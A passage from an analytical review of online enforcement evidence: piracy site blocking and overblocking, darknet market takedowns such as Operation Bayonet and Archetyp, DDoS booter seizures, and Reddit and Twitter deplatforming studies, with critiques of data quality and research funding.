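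They also considered a rival explanation, that a big wave of blocks frightens people by signalling that the authorities are serious. Fear should reduce every kind of piracy. In 2013, however, visits to unblocked cyberlockers fell but visits to unblocked torrent sites did not, and several of the blocked sites were link sites that people had used to find files on cyberlockers. Greater difficulty finding pirated files fits that pattern better than fear does.

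The inference is reasonable, but the data are thin. The argument supports one explanation by ruling out another, so it holds only if one of the two is correct. It also relies on the 2013 torrent figures, but heavy users' torrent visits were already growing faster than light users' before that year's block. Nobody measured how long people spent searching.

The waves differed in more than the number of sites blocked. Netflix launched in Britain in January 2012, four months before the block on The Pirate Bay, and was familiar by late 2013. The growth of this legal alternative may explain some of the improvement between the first wave and the later ones. Three waves are too few to separate its effect from that of blocking more sites.

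An experiment by Sivan, Smith and Telang (2019), two of whom also worked on the British study, provides better evidence that small increases in search effort matter. Moving pirate links lower in search results significantly increased legal film viewing. This supports the mechanism, but it cannot show that blocking 19 sites makes pirated films harder to find and blocking one does not.

### India and Brazil

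Danaher, Smith, Telang and Sivan have since repeated the British analysis on newer blocks. According to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, India blocked 380 sites in December 2019 and visits to legal services rose by 8.1%. Blocking another 173 sites in India in September 2020 raised them by 3.1%, and blocking 174 sites in Brazil in July 2021 raised them by 5.2%. Visits to unblocked piracy sites did not increase significantly in India, but they did in Brazil, so some displacement occurred there alongside the gain for legal services.

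Those three percentages cover everyone in the panels, including people who had never used the blocked sites. *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith, 2026), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, gives the increases for affected users alone, which were 48.3% and 53.6% in India and 9.1% in Brazil. Only the Brazilian figure resembles the British result. The Indian figures are several times larger and apply to a small minority of users.

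An older Brazilian case is an exception to the rule that closing one site achieves nothing. On 18 November 2015, federal police raided MegafilmesHD, a Portuguese-language link site with about 60 million visits a month. In *From Bootleg to Binge*, Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025) followed 2,557 Brazilians for three months before and three months after the raid. About 40% had used the site, and the rest served as the comparison group.

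After the raid on MegafilmesHD, affected users visited other link sites 20% more often and spent 61% more time on them. They also visited Netflix 6% more often and spent 11% more time on it. Among people who had not used Netflix before the raid, heavier users of MegafilmesHD were more likely to start.

Total piracy seems to have fallen as well. Before the raid, the average person across the whole panel spent 57 minutes a month on MegafilmesHD and 33 minutes on other piracy sites. Afterward, they spent 1 minute and 54 minutes. Other piracy sites gained about two-fifths of the time MegafilmesHD lost, and total time on piracy sites fell by 38%. This simple before-and-after comparison covers only personal computers and sites on the researchers' list, so it could miss a move to phones. Still, a large increase at rival sites is compatible with a substantial net reduction in piracy.

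Closing MegafilmesHD in Brazil helped Netflix, but blocking The Pirate Bay in Britain did not. The state of the legal market explains this difference at least as well as the dominance and convenience of MegafilmesHD, which Danaher and colleagues point to. By 2015 Netflix was well established in Brazil, with more than 70% of the subscription market. The Pirate Bay was also the most popular piracy site in Britain, so dominance doesn't clearly distinguish the two cases.

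### Megaupload and Kino.to

Two earlier closures each removed a leading service entirely, but their results were very different. Megaupload was a cyberlocker holding more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files. Danaher and Smith (2014) found that its closure raised studios' digital film revenues by 6.5–8.5%. Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017) found that after the closure, box-office revenues were higher for big films but lower for smaller, independent ones, possibly because piracy had been publicizing them. A restriction can therefore help an industry as a whole while hurting some of its members.

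Kino.to was a German link site with 79% of the market for pirate streaming when the authorities closed it in June 2011. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) compared the browsing records of 5,000 people in Germany with those of 5,000 in each of France, Italy and Britain. German visits to piracy sites fell by only 4.5% relative to the other countries. Former Kino.to users cut their piracy by 27%, far less than expected from the site's market share, and there was little sign of a move to licensed services.

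Kino.to was easier to replace than Megaupload. Closing Megaupload destroyed the files and broke every link that pointed to them, but Kino.to held only links, which somebody else could list again. In the six months after Kino.to closed, one existing rival took about a third of the German market, a new site called KinoX.to took another third, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. Any later enforcement had to deal with many sites instead of one.

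Within days of Megaupload's closure, the competing cyberlockers Filesonic and Fileserve restricted downloads to the person who had uploaded the file, which made them useless for piracy. Many others followed. Some of the revenue gain therefore probably came from restrictions at services that police had not acted against, an effect known as diffusion of benefits.

After Kino.to closed, people who had never used the site but clicked on news articles about its closure increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35%. Aguiar and colleagues trace most of the increase to articles that named alternative sites or told readers they need not fear prosecution for streaming. People already curious about piracy are more likely to click on such articles, so the news may not have caused all of the increase. Total piracy still fell, but by less than it would have without the publicity.

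### Four countries in Southeast Asia

Most of these studies examine one country at a time. *When Does Website Blocking Actually Work?* (Herps, Watters and colleagues, 2025) compared four countries that blocked piracy sites with two, Thailand and the Philippines, that had no systematic blocking. It tracked traffic to each country's 10,000 most popular websites every two weeks from April 2020 to April 2022.

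| Country | Who orders a block, and how quickly it takes effect | Change in piracy traffic | Change in legal streaming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Government agency, within 24 hours | −58.8% | +15% |
| Malaysia | Agency with judicial oversight, 48–96 hours | −53.6% | +8% |
| Vietnam | Government agency, a few days | −49.6% | Negligible |
| Singapore | Courts, often several months | −9.5% | Negligible |

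Singapore blocked 243 sites in four batches and barely reduced piracy, so blocking many sites is not enough by itself. Herps and colleagues attribute the difference between Singapore and Indonesia to speed and follow-up. Indonesia's regulator found and blocked sites that reappeared at new addresses, while operators in Singapore had months to prepare.

That explanation is plausible, but the study is weak evidence. The four countries differ in many ways besides the speed of their regulators, and the period covers the pandemic, when streaming of every kind was changing fast. The controls do not clearly support the headline figures either. Over the two years, piracy took a larger share of traffic in Malaysia, which blocked 410 sites, than in the Philippines, which had no comparable programme. A list of the top 10,000 websites also leaves out small new pirate sites, where displaced users might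 go.

### How long the effects last, and who paid for the research

| Action studied | Period observed afterwards | Interested parties behind the study |
|---|---|---|
| British blocks, 2012–2014 | Three months each | Research centre that receives film-studio money |
| MegafilmesHD closure | Three months | The same centre |
| Blocks in India and Brazil | A few months | The same centre |
| Kino.to closure | Six months | Portugal's public science foundation supported the work; one author was at the European Commission |
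| Blocks in Southeast Asia | Two years in all, with blocking throughout | The Coalition Against Piracy, an industry group, supplied the blocking records |

The centre is Carnegie Mellon University's Initiative for Digital Entertainment Analytics. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios and lobbies for site blocking around the world, has given it several million dollars since 2012, including about $1 million a year recently, according to TorrentFreak. The gifts carry no conditions. Danaher says the centre guarantees the right to publish whatever the results show, and the team did publish its finding on The Pirate Bay, which was unhelpful to the association.

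One group of researchers produced most of the evidence that blocking helps legal services. The closest thing to an outside check comes from Peukert and Claussen, who found no gain in legal consumption from closing Kino.to but did find one, for big films, from closing Megaupload. Their results suggest that the type of service closed matters more than who sponsored the research.

The short observation periods are a bigger weakness. In an earlier version of the Kino.to study for the European Commission, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert called the fall in piracy significant but short-lived. TorrentFreak reports that an Italian study of more than two dozen sites also found that users relapsed, which suggests that blocking many sites does not solve the problem permanently. Poort and colleagues found no lasting fall in the number of people downloading illegally after the Dutch block on The Pirate Bay.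 They noted that the effects of legal action against file sharing typically fade within about six months.

If that is the usual pattern, a three-month study ends just too early to capture it. In the British data, the gain in legal viewing lasted the full three months, but what happened after that is unknown. Danaher told TorrentFreak that he would like to follow users for longer, but that the available panels shrink rapidly as the period grows. Marcus and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable estimate of how long the effects of blocking last.

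Sweden's experience suggests that the effects of enforcement last only if the effort continues. A 2009 law that made it easier to pursue file sharers raised music sales by 36% for six months, but sales returned to normal as enforcement slackened. Site blocks probably need continued effort too, because the block list goes out of date as soon as site operators change address.

### The cost to lawful websites

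The formula for net reduction leaves out harm to lawful users, which has been considerable in some countries. The best-documented case is Italy's Piracy Shield, run by the communications regulator AGCOM. Rights holders report addresses carrying pirated broadcasts, usually of football, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes, without a judge reviewing the request first. By January 2026 the system had blocked about 65,000 domain names and 14,000 IP addresses.

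Many unrelated websites can share one IP address. In February 2024 Piracy Shield blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of sites. In October 2024 a rights holder reported a Google Drive domain by mistake, and Italians lost access to their stored files for 12 hours.

APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025), a post on the Asia-Pacific internet address registry's blog, summarizes a measurement study of less conspicuous damage. The researchers checked a leaked copy of the secret blocklist against official lookup tools, then searched records of which domains used the blocked addresses. In June 2025 the list had cut off 6,712 other domains completely and 402 partly. The researchers confirmed that more than 500 of these were working websites unrelated to streaming, a figure they consider a minimum. The typical affected domain stayed blocked for months.

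Displacement made the damage to lawful businesses worse. Many blocked pirate sites soon reappeared at addresses that were not on the list. Pirates often rent an address briefly and move on when it is blocked, but the block almost never expires. A lawful business that later rents the address may not know that Italians cannot reach it until a customer complains.

Spain had similar trouble in 2025, when blocks during football matches took down about 3,300 lawful services. A court had allowed the football league LaLiga to update its own list of addresses to block each week. The company behind OpenDNS, a service that looks up web addresses for its users, withdrew from Belgium for three months rather than comply with a blocking order that let a broadcaster add domains at will.

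Testimony to the US House Judiciary Committee in favour of site-blocking laws described examples of overblocking, in which a block also catches lawful sites, as "rare to the point of nonexistence". That is roughly true of Britain but false of Italy. In Britain, the High Court requires technical evidence that a proposed block will spare lawful sites and usually limits its orders to two years. Marcus and colleagues found no notable case of overblocking in the British record, though they add that the owner of a small website might never find out why visitors had vanished.

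Nord Security, which sells NordVPN, requested and supported the CEPS assessment. The company has an interest in the subject because in May 2025 a French court ordered NordVPN and four rivals to block 203 domains. The sponsorship gives little reason to doubt the assessment's account of Italian overblocking, which agrees with separate measurements on the APNIC blog. The assessment's advice to rely more on lower prices and wider availability deserves closer scrutiny.

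The benefits and the harm come largely from different policies. The British gains came from court-supervised blocking of film and television sites' domain names, while the worst damage came from quickly blocking shared IP addresses to protect live sport. A match loses most of its value when it ends, so rights holders need a block within minutes, which is faster than any court can check a request. None of the studies above estimates how much Piracy Shield has reduced piracy or raised subscriptions, so we can't tell whether Italy saw comparable gains.

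### Which users give up

British figures suggest that the heaviest users of pirate sites included both the most persistent evaders of blocks and the people most likely to take up paid streaming. In 2014, the 122 people who had visited the blocked sites more than 50 times a month increased their visits to paid streaming from 1.0 to 3.2 a month. People who had hardly used the sites went from 1.5 to 2.2, in line with the general growth of streaming. Heavy pirates also turned to VPNs after the 2012 and 2013 blocks.

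Someone who watches pirated films every night may have no particular attachment to piracy. They want the film, and a legal service sells the same one. "Casual" is a useful description here only if it means that people care little where the film comes from, and how often they pirate is a poor measure of that.

Ability to pay also seems to matter. After the MegafilmesHD raid, unemployed people increased their time on Netflix less than others, and students' visits to Netflix seemed to rise less too. Professional-class users moved to other piracy sites more than average, perhaps because they were better at finding them, and women did so less than men. The researchers tested many such differences in a small panel without correcting for the number of tests, so any one of them could be due to chance.

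In a survey of more than 25,000 EU residents by the EU's intellectual property office, cited in the CEPS assessment, 43% of those who used illegal sources said lower prices might make them stop. The office also found that film piracy fell from 2.6 visits per internet user a month in January 2017 to 0.9 at the end of 2023. Marcus and colleagues attribute the decline to better and cheaper legal services. They are probably right in part, but site blocking spread across Europe in the same years, so the decline alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

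Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira found that blocking piracy sites reduced internet traffic in a market where few people used services such as Netflix, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*. This suggests that some people give up even when they have little to switch to. However, the data mostly covered torrents, so the study could have missed users who moved to pirate streaming.

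There is reasonably good evidence that blocking several popular piracy sites at once makes some users stop pirating and moves a modest number of them to legal services, at least for a few months. The evidence on longer-term effects is weak. The result also depends on users being able to get the same product legally, which isn't possible with many other harms. When someone leaves a pirate site for Netflix, the switch does no harm and the film industry gains a customer. Without a legal service, a blocked user would have to do without or look harder for another pirate site. Buyers of stolen card numbers or cyberattacks always face that choice because there are no legal sellers.

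## Darknet markets and attack-for-hire sites: does a closed trade come back?

Buyers of illegal drugs have no legal supplier, so if police close the website they use, they can look for another, go back to a street dealer or stop buying. Sellers have more to lose, because their reputation may disappear with the site.

### How a darknet market works

A darknet market is an online marketplace reached through Tor, software that hides the location of both the visitor and the server. Independent sellers, called vendors, list their goods, mostly drugs. Buyers pay in cryptocurrency and receive the goods by post.

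A buyer who receives nothing can't go to court, so the markets rely on escrow and reviews. In escrow, the market holds the payment until the buyer confirms delivery. Reviews let buyers check a vendor's record before ordering, which gives established vendors a large advantage over newcomers.

Vendors prove who they are with a username and a PGP key, a cryptographic key that lets them sign messages nobody else can forge. If a market closes, a vendor can open an account elsewhere and sign a message with the old key, so buyers know they are dealing with the same person. A vendor who fears that police have linked the old identity to a real name can abandon it, but has to start again with no reviews.

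Escrow also lets a market's administrators disappear with users' money, known as an exit scam. Markets therefore close often, with or without police action, so vendors are used to moving. Man, Sutherland and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in the availability and types of drugs sold on the internet*, monitored 15 markets between October 2024 and September 2025, and five closed. Police seized one, two probably ended in exit scams, one shut down voluntarily and one closed for unknown reasons.

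Arguments about closures often confuse whether sites return, whether trade recovers and whether people are harmed less. A closed site can come back under its old name or a new one. Trade can recover even if no closed site returns, because buyers go to competitors. Harm can rise or fall whatever happens to online trade, and may rise if buyers switch to street drugs that are more dangerous than those on the closed site.

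### Operation Bayonet

In 2017 the largest market was AlphaBay, which had more than 40,000 vendors and 200,000 buyers according to Jeff Sessions, then US attorney general. Dutch police had spent a year investigating Hansa, a much smaller competitor, after a tip about the location of its server. In June police arrested Hansa's administrators in Germany, and the Dutch copied the site to servers in Lithuania and kept it running.

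AlphaBay went offline on 4 July. The FBI had closed it but said nothing, so users didn't know whether it was a police raid or an exit scam. Many moved to Hansa, where Dutch police had switched off the encryption of private messages and could read the street addresses buyers sent to vendors. On 20 July the Dutch police closed Hansa too and announced that they had been running it for 27 days. The FBI then said it had closed AlphaBay.

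Police wanted people to distrust the markets that stayed open, since police might be running those as well. The drawback, compared with an ordinary closure, was that people bought and sold drugs for 27 days on a site that police controlled.

### How quickly trade recovered

Dittus (2017), in *A distributed resilience among darknet markets?*, estimated weekly sales from buyers' reviews. He and two colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute had started collecting the data a few weeks before the closures. Total sales dropped when AlphaBay closed, and Hansa's more than doubled the following week. Within a month, total sales had returned to their previous level.

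Buyers often post reviews days or weeks after a sale, so these estimates are rough from week to week. The published series also ends at the end of July, less than two weeks after Hansa closed, which is too soon to tell whether the loss of trust did lasting damage.

Payment data suggest a slower recovery. In *Does Shutting Down Dark Web Markets Kill People?*, Stanley (2026) cites figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Bitcoin flows to darknet markets fell by about 60% after the closures and took about six months to recover. The flows totaled $603 million in 2018, down from a peak of roughly $700 million in 2017.

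Chainalysis counts only Bitcoin and only markets it has identified, so it could miss buyers who switched to a new market or to another currency. Its figures include deposits and withdrawals as well as sales. The true recovery time is probably between one and six months.

Earlier closures had done even less. Police shut down Silk Road, the first big darknet market, in 2013 and its successor in 2014. Carnegie Mellon researchers found that total trade was higher after each closure than before it. The sociologist Isak Ladegaard linked the growth to press coverage, which may have advertised the markets, much as news of Kino.to's closure advertised German piracy sites.

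### What the vendors lost

The Hansa trap may have done damage that sales figures don't measure. In *Lost in the Dream?*, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) collected registration dates from the forum of Dream Market, which became the largest market after the operation. They found that about 20 people a day were joining in early 2017, and more than 60 a day from July.

The newcomers included 220 vendors who registered between 1 July and 1 September. Van Wegberg and Verburgh looked up each one on Grams, a search engine that linked vendors across markets by username or PGP key.

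| Vendors who joined Dream Market | Number | Share of the 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable to AlphaBay or Hansa, with the same username and key | About 86 | 39% |
| Traceable to AlphaBay or Hansa, with a new username, key or both | About 45 | 20% |
| No traceable past on another market | 89 | 40% |

Only 2% of the 220 came from Hansa alone. AlphaBay vendors arrived steadily after their market closed, but the flow levelled off at about the time Hansa shut, while the number of vendors with no known past kept rising. Van Wegberg and Verburgh infer that some of these were experienced vendors who had abandoned their reputations out of fear. They support this with a handful of vendors who had changed both username and key but could still be identified, for example because they had registered the new key with an old email address.

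This suggests that some vendors started over, but it doesn't establish how many. Some of the 89 were probably real beginners, and van Wegberg and Verburgh do not give the share of unknown vendors in an ordinary month, so 40% may not be unusual. Hansa was small, which would explain why few of its vendors turned up. The flow from AlphaBay may have levelled off because everyone who wanted to move had already done so. Nobody can repeat the analysis, because Grams closed in December 2017.

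Even if the inference is right, it doesn't contradict the recovery in sales. A vendor who loses years of reviews loses customers, but those customers can buy from someone else. Total trade would fall only if distrust also made buyers give up, or left too few trusted vendors to serve them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web* reports that distrust spread on criminal sites, where the security company Trend Micro found widespread worry about police monitoring and exit scams. Trend Micro also found a new site, DarkNet Trust, that addressed this distrust by verifying vendors' identities.

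### Vendors follow one another

When a darknet market closes, other markets compete for its vendors, who watch each other before choosing where to go. Waldner and Moeller (2024), in *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors*, traced 83 Swedish vendors after the closure of Flugsvamp 3.0, a market for drugs sent by post within Sweden. Its administrators shut it on 30 October 2021, citing security reasons. A site called Flugsvamp 4.0 opened three days later, but rumours of fraud surrounded it and most of the vendors moved to Archetyp, a German-run market.

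The vendors with the most daily sales tended to move first, and discussions on Swedish forums suggest that others followed them. The example of successful sellers kept the trade together when a familiar name wasn't enough. The study uses data from Archetyp, so it shows how vendors moved but not how many quit. It also doesn't show how vendors respond to the police, because the administrators closed the market themselves.

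In *The network of online stolen data markets*, Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues (2023) mapped vendors' moves between markets. These moves connected nearly all the markets, directly or through others, and the network remained stable after a police operation.

### Closing several markets in a row

The first sign that repeated closures might work better than single ones came in 2019, when three of the largest markets shut. Dream Market's administrators closed it in the spring, German police seized Wall Street Market in April, and an Italian operation later took down Berlusconi. Researchers at the Australian National University tracked opioid listings on 12 markets throughout 2019.

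According to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *New research reveals the impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, total opioid listings rose after the Dream market closed, as its vendors spread to other markets. Wall Street had carried most of the fentanyl listings, but its vendors also moved elsewhere when it closed. Total opioid listings fell significantly only after the closure of Berlusconi, which had grown by taking in vendors from markets that had closed earlier.

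This resembles the piracy result, in which blocking many sites reduced use more than blocking one, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from one sequence of three closures with no comparison group. According to the abstract of the full report, the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, closures also raised prices and reduced the supply of fentanyl in particular, but most effects were short-lived.

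### Archetyp, 2025

By 2025 Archetyp had more than half a million users. On 16 June a German-led operation replaced its homepage with a seizure notice. Police arrested eight suspects, including the site's suspected founder, and froze €7.8 million.

Fares, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that vendors were back on forums within hours of Archetyp's closure, posting signed proofs of identity so that buyers could find them. Archetyp had grown by encouraging vendors from earlier markets to do the same. Within 48 hours, fraudsters had opened imitations such as "Archetyp V2". Many vendors moved to Abacus, which could not handle the traffic and vanished a few weeks later in a suspected exit scam.

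The episode suggests that the suspicion Bayonet created had lasted but no longer stopped people from changing markets. When Archetyp started failing in the weeks before the seizure, users debated whether police had infiltrated it. They still moved to a new market within days.

The best available measure of the effect comes from researchers at the University of New South Wales, who count drug listings on the markets they monitor. Man and colleagues found 39,554 listings in May 2025. In June there were 26,462, a third fewer (Man, Sutherland and colleagues, 2026). The count was back to 39,288 by September and was 55,785 in May 2026.

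Some of the later growth is because the researchers added seven markets to their list in 2026. Without those, the May 2026 total is 46,884, still 19% more than before the seizure. The drop in June probably exaggerates the loss of trade, because a vendor who sells on three markets and loses one loses a third of their listings but perhaps none of their stock. Man and colleagues warn that listings are only a proxy for availability and don't measure sales.

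A return to the old level can hide a reduction if the trade had been growing. Listings grew by about 5% a month in the year before the seizure, and at that rate they would have reached about 72,000 by May 2026. But growth that fast seldom lasts, and part of it came from markets that the researchers had newly added, so the shortfall is only weak evidence that the seizure had a lasting effect.

Police have since focused more on arresting individuals. Zorz (2026), in *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*, reports arrests in 14 countries between May 2025 and October 2026. Arrests target the part of the trade that moves most easily, since a vendor in prison can't post a signed message on a new market. But far fewer people were arrested than used Archetyp, and it is too early to know whether the arrests deterred others.

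### Attack-for-hire sites

The most thorough study of an online closure concerns a different trade, the sale of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. In these attacks, many machines flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters sell them by subscription, often for around $20 a month. Their customers are mostly young and unskilled. Some use the attacks to knock opponents out of online games, and others to disrupt school exams.

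On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 it seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters. British and Dutch police took part in the campaign, and Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters and warned the people who signed up.

For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) worked with the police and had unusually good data. The seized domains redirected visitors to a page the researchers ran, so they could count every attempt to use a closed site. They also collected traffic estimates for the sites that reopened, four separate counts of attacks, and messages from forums and Telegram channels.

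In the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Nine of them had also been seized in the first wave, and they set up a new domain faster the second time. American registrars, which US authorities can order to hand over a domain, held 88% of the domains in the first wave but 69% in the second. The numbers are small, but the drop is consistent with operators moving out of US reach.

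The reopened attack-for-hire sites looked much like the old ones and usually had nearly the same address, but they drew 80–90% less traffic, so most customers seem not to have followed them. Of the people who tried to reach a seized site, identified by IP address, 25% tried more than one, so at least a quarter already knew of an alternative.

**Volume of attacks.** Vu and colleagues modelled each count of attacks, allowing for long-term trends and the time of year. They estimated that attacks fell by 20–40% overall after the first wave, for about six weeks at most. The second wave had no statistically significant effect on any count.

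| Source of the count | Attacks per week, before and after the first wave | Modelled change after the first wave | Modelled change at Christmas 2021, with no seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoy servers | 45,000 → 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 → 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT, a security company | 100,000 → 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own published totals | 55 million → 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

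The table shows the model's coefficients converted to percentages. The first three rows cover attacks that use UDP, a protocol that booters often exploit. Other attacks in NETSCOUT's data did not fall significantly.

The last column is a reason for caution. The police chose December because attacks on gamers rise during the school holidays, but total attacks often dip around Christmas anyway. In two of the four datasets, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, a year before the seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. They still think the seizures had some effect, because the 2022 fall appears in all four datasets and the 2021 fall doesn't.

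If attacks did fall by 20–40% for six weeks, the seizures prevented only 2–5% of a year's attacks. The benefit was larger for people who would have been attacked over the holidays, and nothing suggests that the seizures increased attacks later. Police seized 27 more booters in December 2024, so the total effect depends on how often they can repeat the seizures.

Half the sites came back within days, but they lost most of their visitors. Neither figure predicts how many attacks there were. The two biggest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both waves, so coverage in the formula was below 0.5 even though police had seized about half of the sites. New, smaller booters carried out much of the rest of the attacks. The sharp fall in traffic to particular sites showed that customers cared little about those brands.

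The campaign did change some people's behaviour. Two operators announced they were leaving, and one advertised for programming work. Forum users, who five years earlier had mostly mocked the police or assumed booters were legal, now warned each other about arrest. Takedowns may push out the least committed operators and leave the trade to the most determined, which would explain why the second wave achieved so little.

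### Fake sites and cheap warnings

The fake booters were a small-scale version of the Hansa trap. They received about 7,000 visits over two months, with a peak of 1,234 on 30 December 2022, and traffic died down about a week later. After the agency revealed the scheme in March 2023, forum users advised each other in a few posts to avoid booters altogether. The police wanted that response, but there is no measure of how many people followed the advice.

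A cheaper measure had a longer-lasting effect. Between December 2017 and June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect faded soon after the campaign ended.

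The advertisements targeted demand, so they left no gap in the market for a rival to fill. But a warning in one country reaches only the people there.

### Harm to people

Each DDoS attack harms somebody, so the number of attacks is a reasonable proxy for harm. Drug sales are a much poorer proxy, because the danger of a drug depends on what is in it and how people take it.

Darknet markets may be safer than street dealing. Vendors depend on reviews, so they have a reason to describe their goods accurately. AlphaBay banned fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most of the rise in US overdoses, and waived fees for vendors who included naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. Closing AlphaBay could have backfired if it sent people back to dealers whose heroin contained fentanyl.

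Stanley tested this with monthly US overdose deaths from 2015 to 2019. He fitted one trend line before the July 2017 closures and another after them, and looked for a jump or a faster rise in deaths. The 12-month total of synthetic opioid deaths grew by 677 a month before the closures and by 290 a month afterwards, so if anything the increase slowed.

Stanley concludes that the epidemic was reaching a turning point anyway and that the closures had no detectable effect. When he ran the same test on dates when nothing had happened, such as January 2018, he found slowdowns of a similar size. Of 30 states with enough data, 20 had a slower rise after July 2017 and eight had a faster one. The slowdown was sharpest in July 2017 in only six states.

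The study also reports an immediate jump of 14,822 deaths in the 12-month total, but this is a misreading of the model. The model counts months from January 2015, so that coefficient is the gap between the two trend lines at the start of the data, not in July 2017. At the date of the closures, the gap is about 2,800. The same calculation gives about 5,400 for both July 2016 and January 2017, before either market closed, so the corrected figure doesn't suggest an effect either.

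The lack of a visible effect on deaths is weak evidence that closures are harmless. Each figure is a total for the previous 12 months, so the July 2017 figure mostly covers the period before the closures. If the closures had caused 100 extra deaths in August, the 12-month total of about 69,000 would have risen by 0.15%. That increase would be too small to see in the data, but 100 deaths would matter a great deal in judging the operation.

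Few drug users buy online. LegitScript, a company that monitors online sales, cites federal surveys in which less than 1% of people's misused pain relievers came from the internet. The figure covers only pain relievers, and people may not admit to buying from a darknet market. But if it is roughly right for other opioids, national death counts could not show a change among so few buyers.

The evidence on street crime is slightly clearer. Stanley cites a 2022 study by Zambiasi that found marijuana-related crime rose for 18 days after darknet markets closed, with no effect on violent crime or other drug offences. Buyers may have gone back to street dealers until they found a new site. A better test of the effect on overdoses would compare areas where many people bought drugs online with areas where few did. Stanley suggests identifying these areas from cryptocurrency payments or from parcels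 seized by postal inspectors.

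## Platform bans: are the users who move more harmful?

Drug buyers will buy from any vendor they trust, but members of an extremist forum want an audience and each other's company, so a ban may change how they behave as well as where they gather. Critics of deplatforming (removing a person or community from an online service) expect banned users to behave worse.

Many followers don't move after a ban, so a ban increases total harm only if the people who do move become harmful enough to outweigh the smaller audience. If nobody evades the ban and 40% of the activity moves, the break-even k is 2.5, meaning the activity that moves would have to become 2.5 times as harmful as before.

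Testing the claim requires measuring both reach and intensity on the old and new platforms. Averages can still mislead. If a tenth of a forum's members write all its abusive posts and only they move to a new site, that site will have much more abuse per user than the forum had, even though nobody has become more abusive. To separate this sorting from a real change in behaviour, researchers have to track the same people before and after the move.

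### Two Reddit communities

In November 2017, Reddit banned r/Incels, a user-run forum for men who call themselves involuntary celibates. In February 2020, it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, from posting. Both communities moved to websites run by their own leaders. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

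| Change after the move, relative to the average before it | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Daily posts | −55% | −73% |
| Daily active users | −65% | −116% |
| Daily newcomers | −30% | −150% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |
| Use of words for the community's favourite targets | −44% | −21% |
| Share of posts about those targets that scored as toxic | +42% | No significant change |

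The fall can exceed 100% because it is measured against the average for the four months before the ban. r/Incels had been growing fast, so by the time of the ban it was well above that average, and the drop was larger than the average itself.

Posts per user rose mostly because the more active members were the ones who moved. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 people who used the same name on r/The_Donald and its new site, and 286 who used the same name on r/Incels and its new site. Before the move, these people had posted far more than the average member. Afterwards, the typical user in this group posted about 43% less in the Trump community and 31% less in the Incel community.

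The share of toxic posts, however, rose by about 32% in the Trump community among people who had written at least one toxic post on each site. The increase among Incels was 10% and not statistically significant. So the change in the Trump community wasn't only due to which users moved, because some of them also wrote more aggressively after the move.

The fall in posting still outweighed the rise in toxicity. With 45% of the posts remaining and a toxic share 1.42 times as high, the number of toxic posts would be 0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64 of its old level, a fall of 36%. The actual fall was probably bigger, because members also mentioned their favourite targets less often. After its initial jump, toxicity in the whole community declined at a rate that would have undone about three-quarters of the increase within 120 days, but it did not decline significantly among the people the researchers could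 follow.

The calculation covers only the official new site for each community. Some members may have gone elsewhere, and the subreddit r/Braincels reportedly became popular after the r/Incels ban until Reddit banned that too. Any abuse posted in those places would reduce the gain.

### What a toxicity score measures

Most of these studies use Perspective, a Google tool that scores text from 0 to 1. In the version used for the Reddit communities, a high score means a post is probably rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.8. They checked only posts that mentioned one of the community's fixations, such as "leftist" or "feminism".

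The study also counted pronouns, because earlier research linked "we" to group identification and "they" to extremism. In the Trump community, use of "we" rose immediately after the move, while use of "they" fell at first and then recovered.

A toxicity score describes how a post reads to a stranger, so a polite message giving a victim's home address would score low, and a crude joke between friends might score high. The score doesn't measure what the writer believes or plans, or how many people saw the post. The scoring tool is also biased against comments that mention marginalised groups and comments in African American English, though this matters less when researchers compare the same community before and after a move.

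Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that toxicity rose because Reddit's moderation no longer applied. If so, members may have been just as angry before the ban but less free to express it. This would make little difference to the people the posts insult, but it would weaken the claim that bans radicalise users, since being allowed to say more doesn't necessarily change what they want to do.

### Banned influencers

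When a platform bans one famous person, most of the followers keep their accounts, so researchers can see what those followers do next. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021) studied Twitter's bans of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, the far-right commentator Milo Yiannopoulos and the comedian Owen Benjamin. They used 49 million tweets from the six months before and after each ban.

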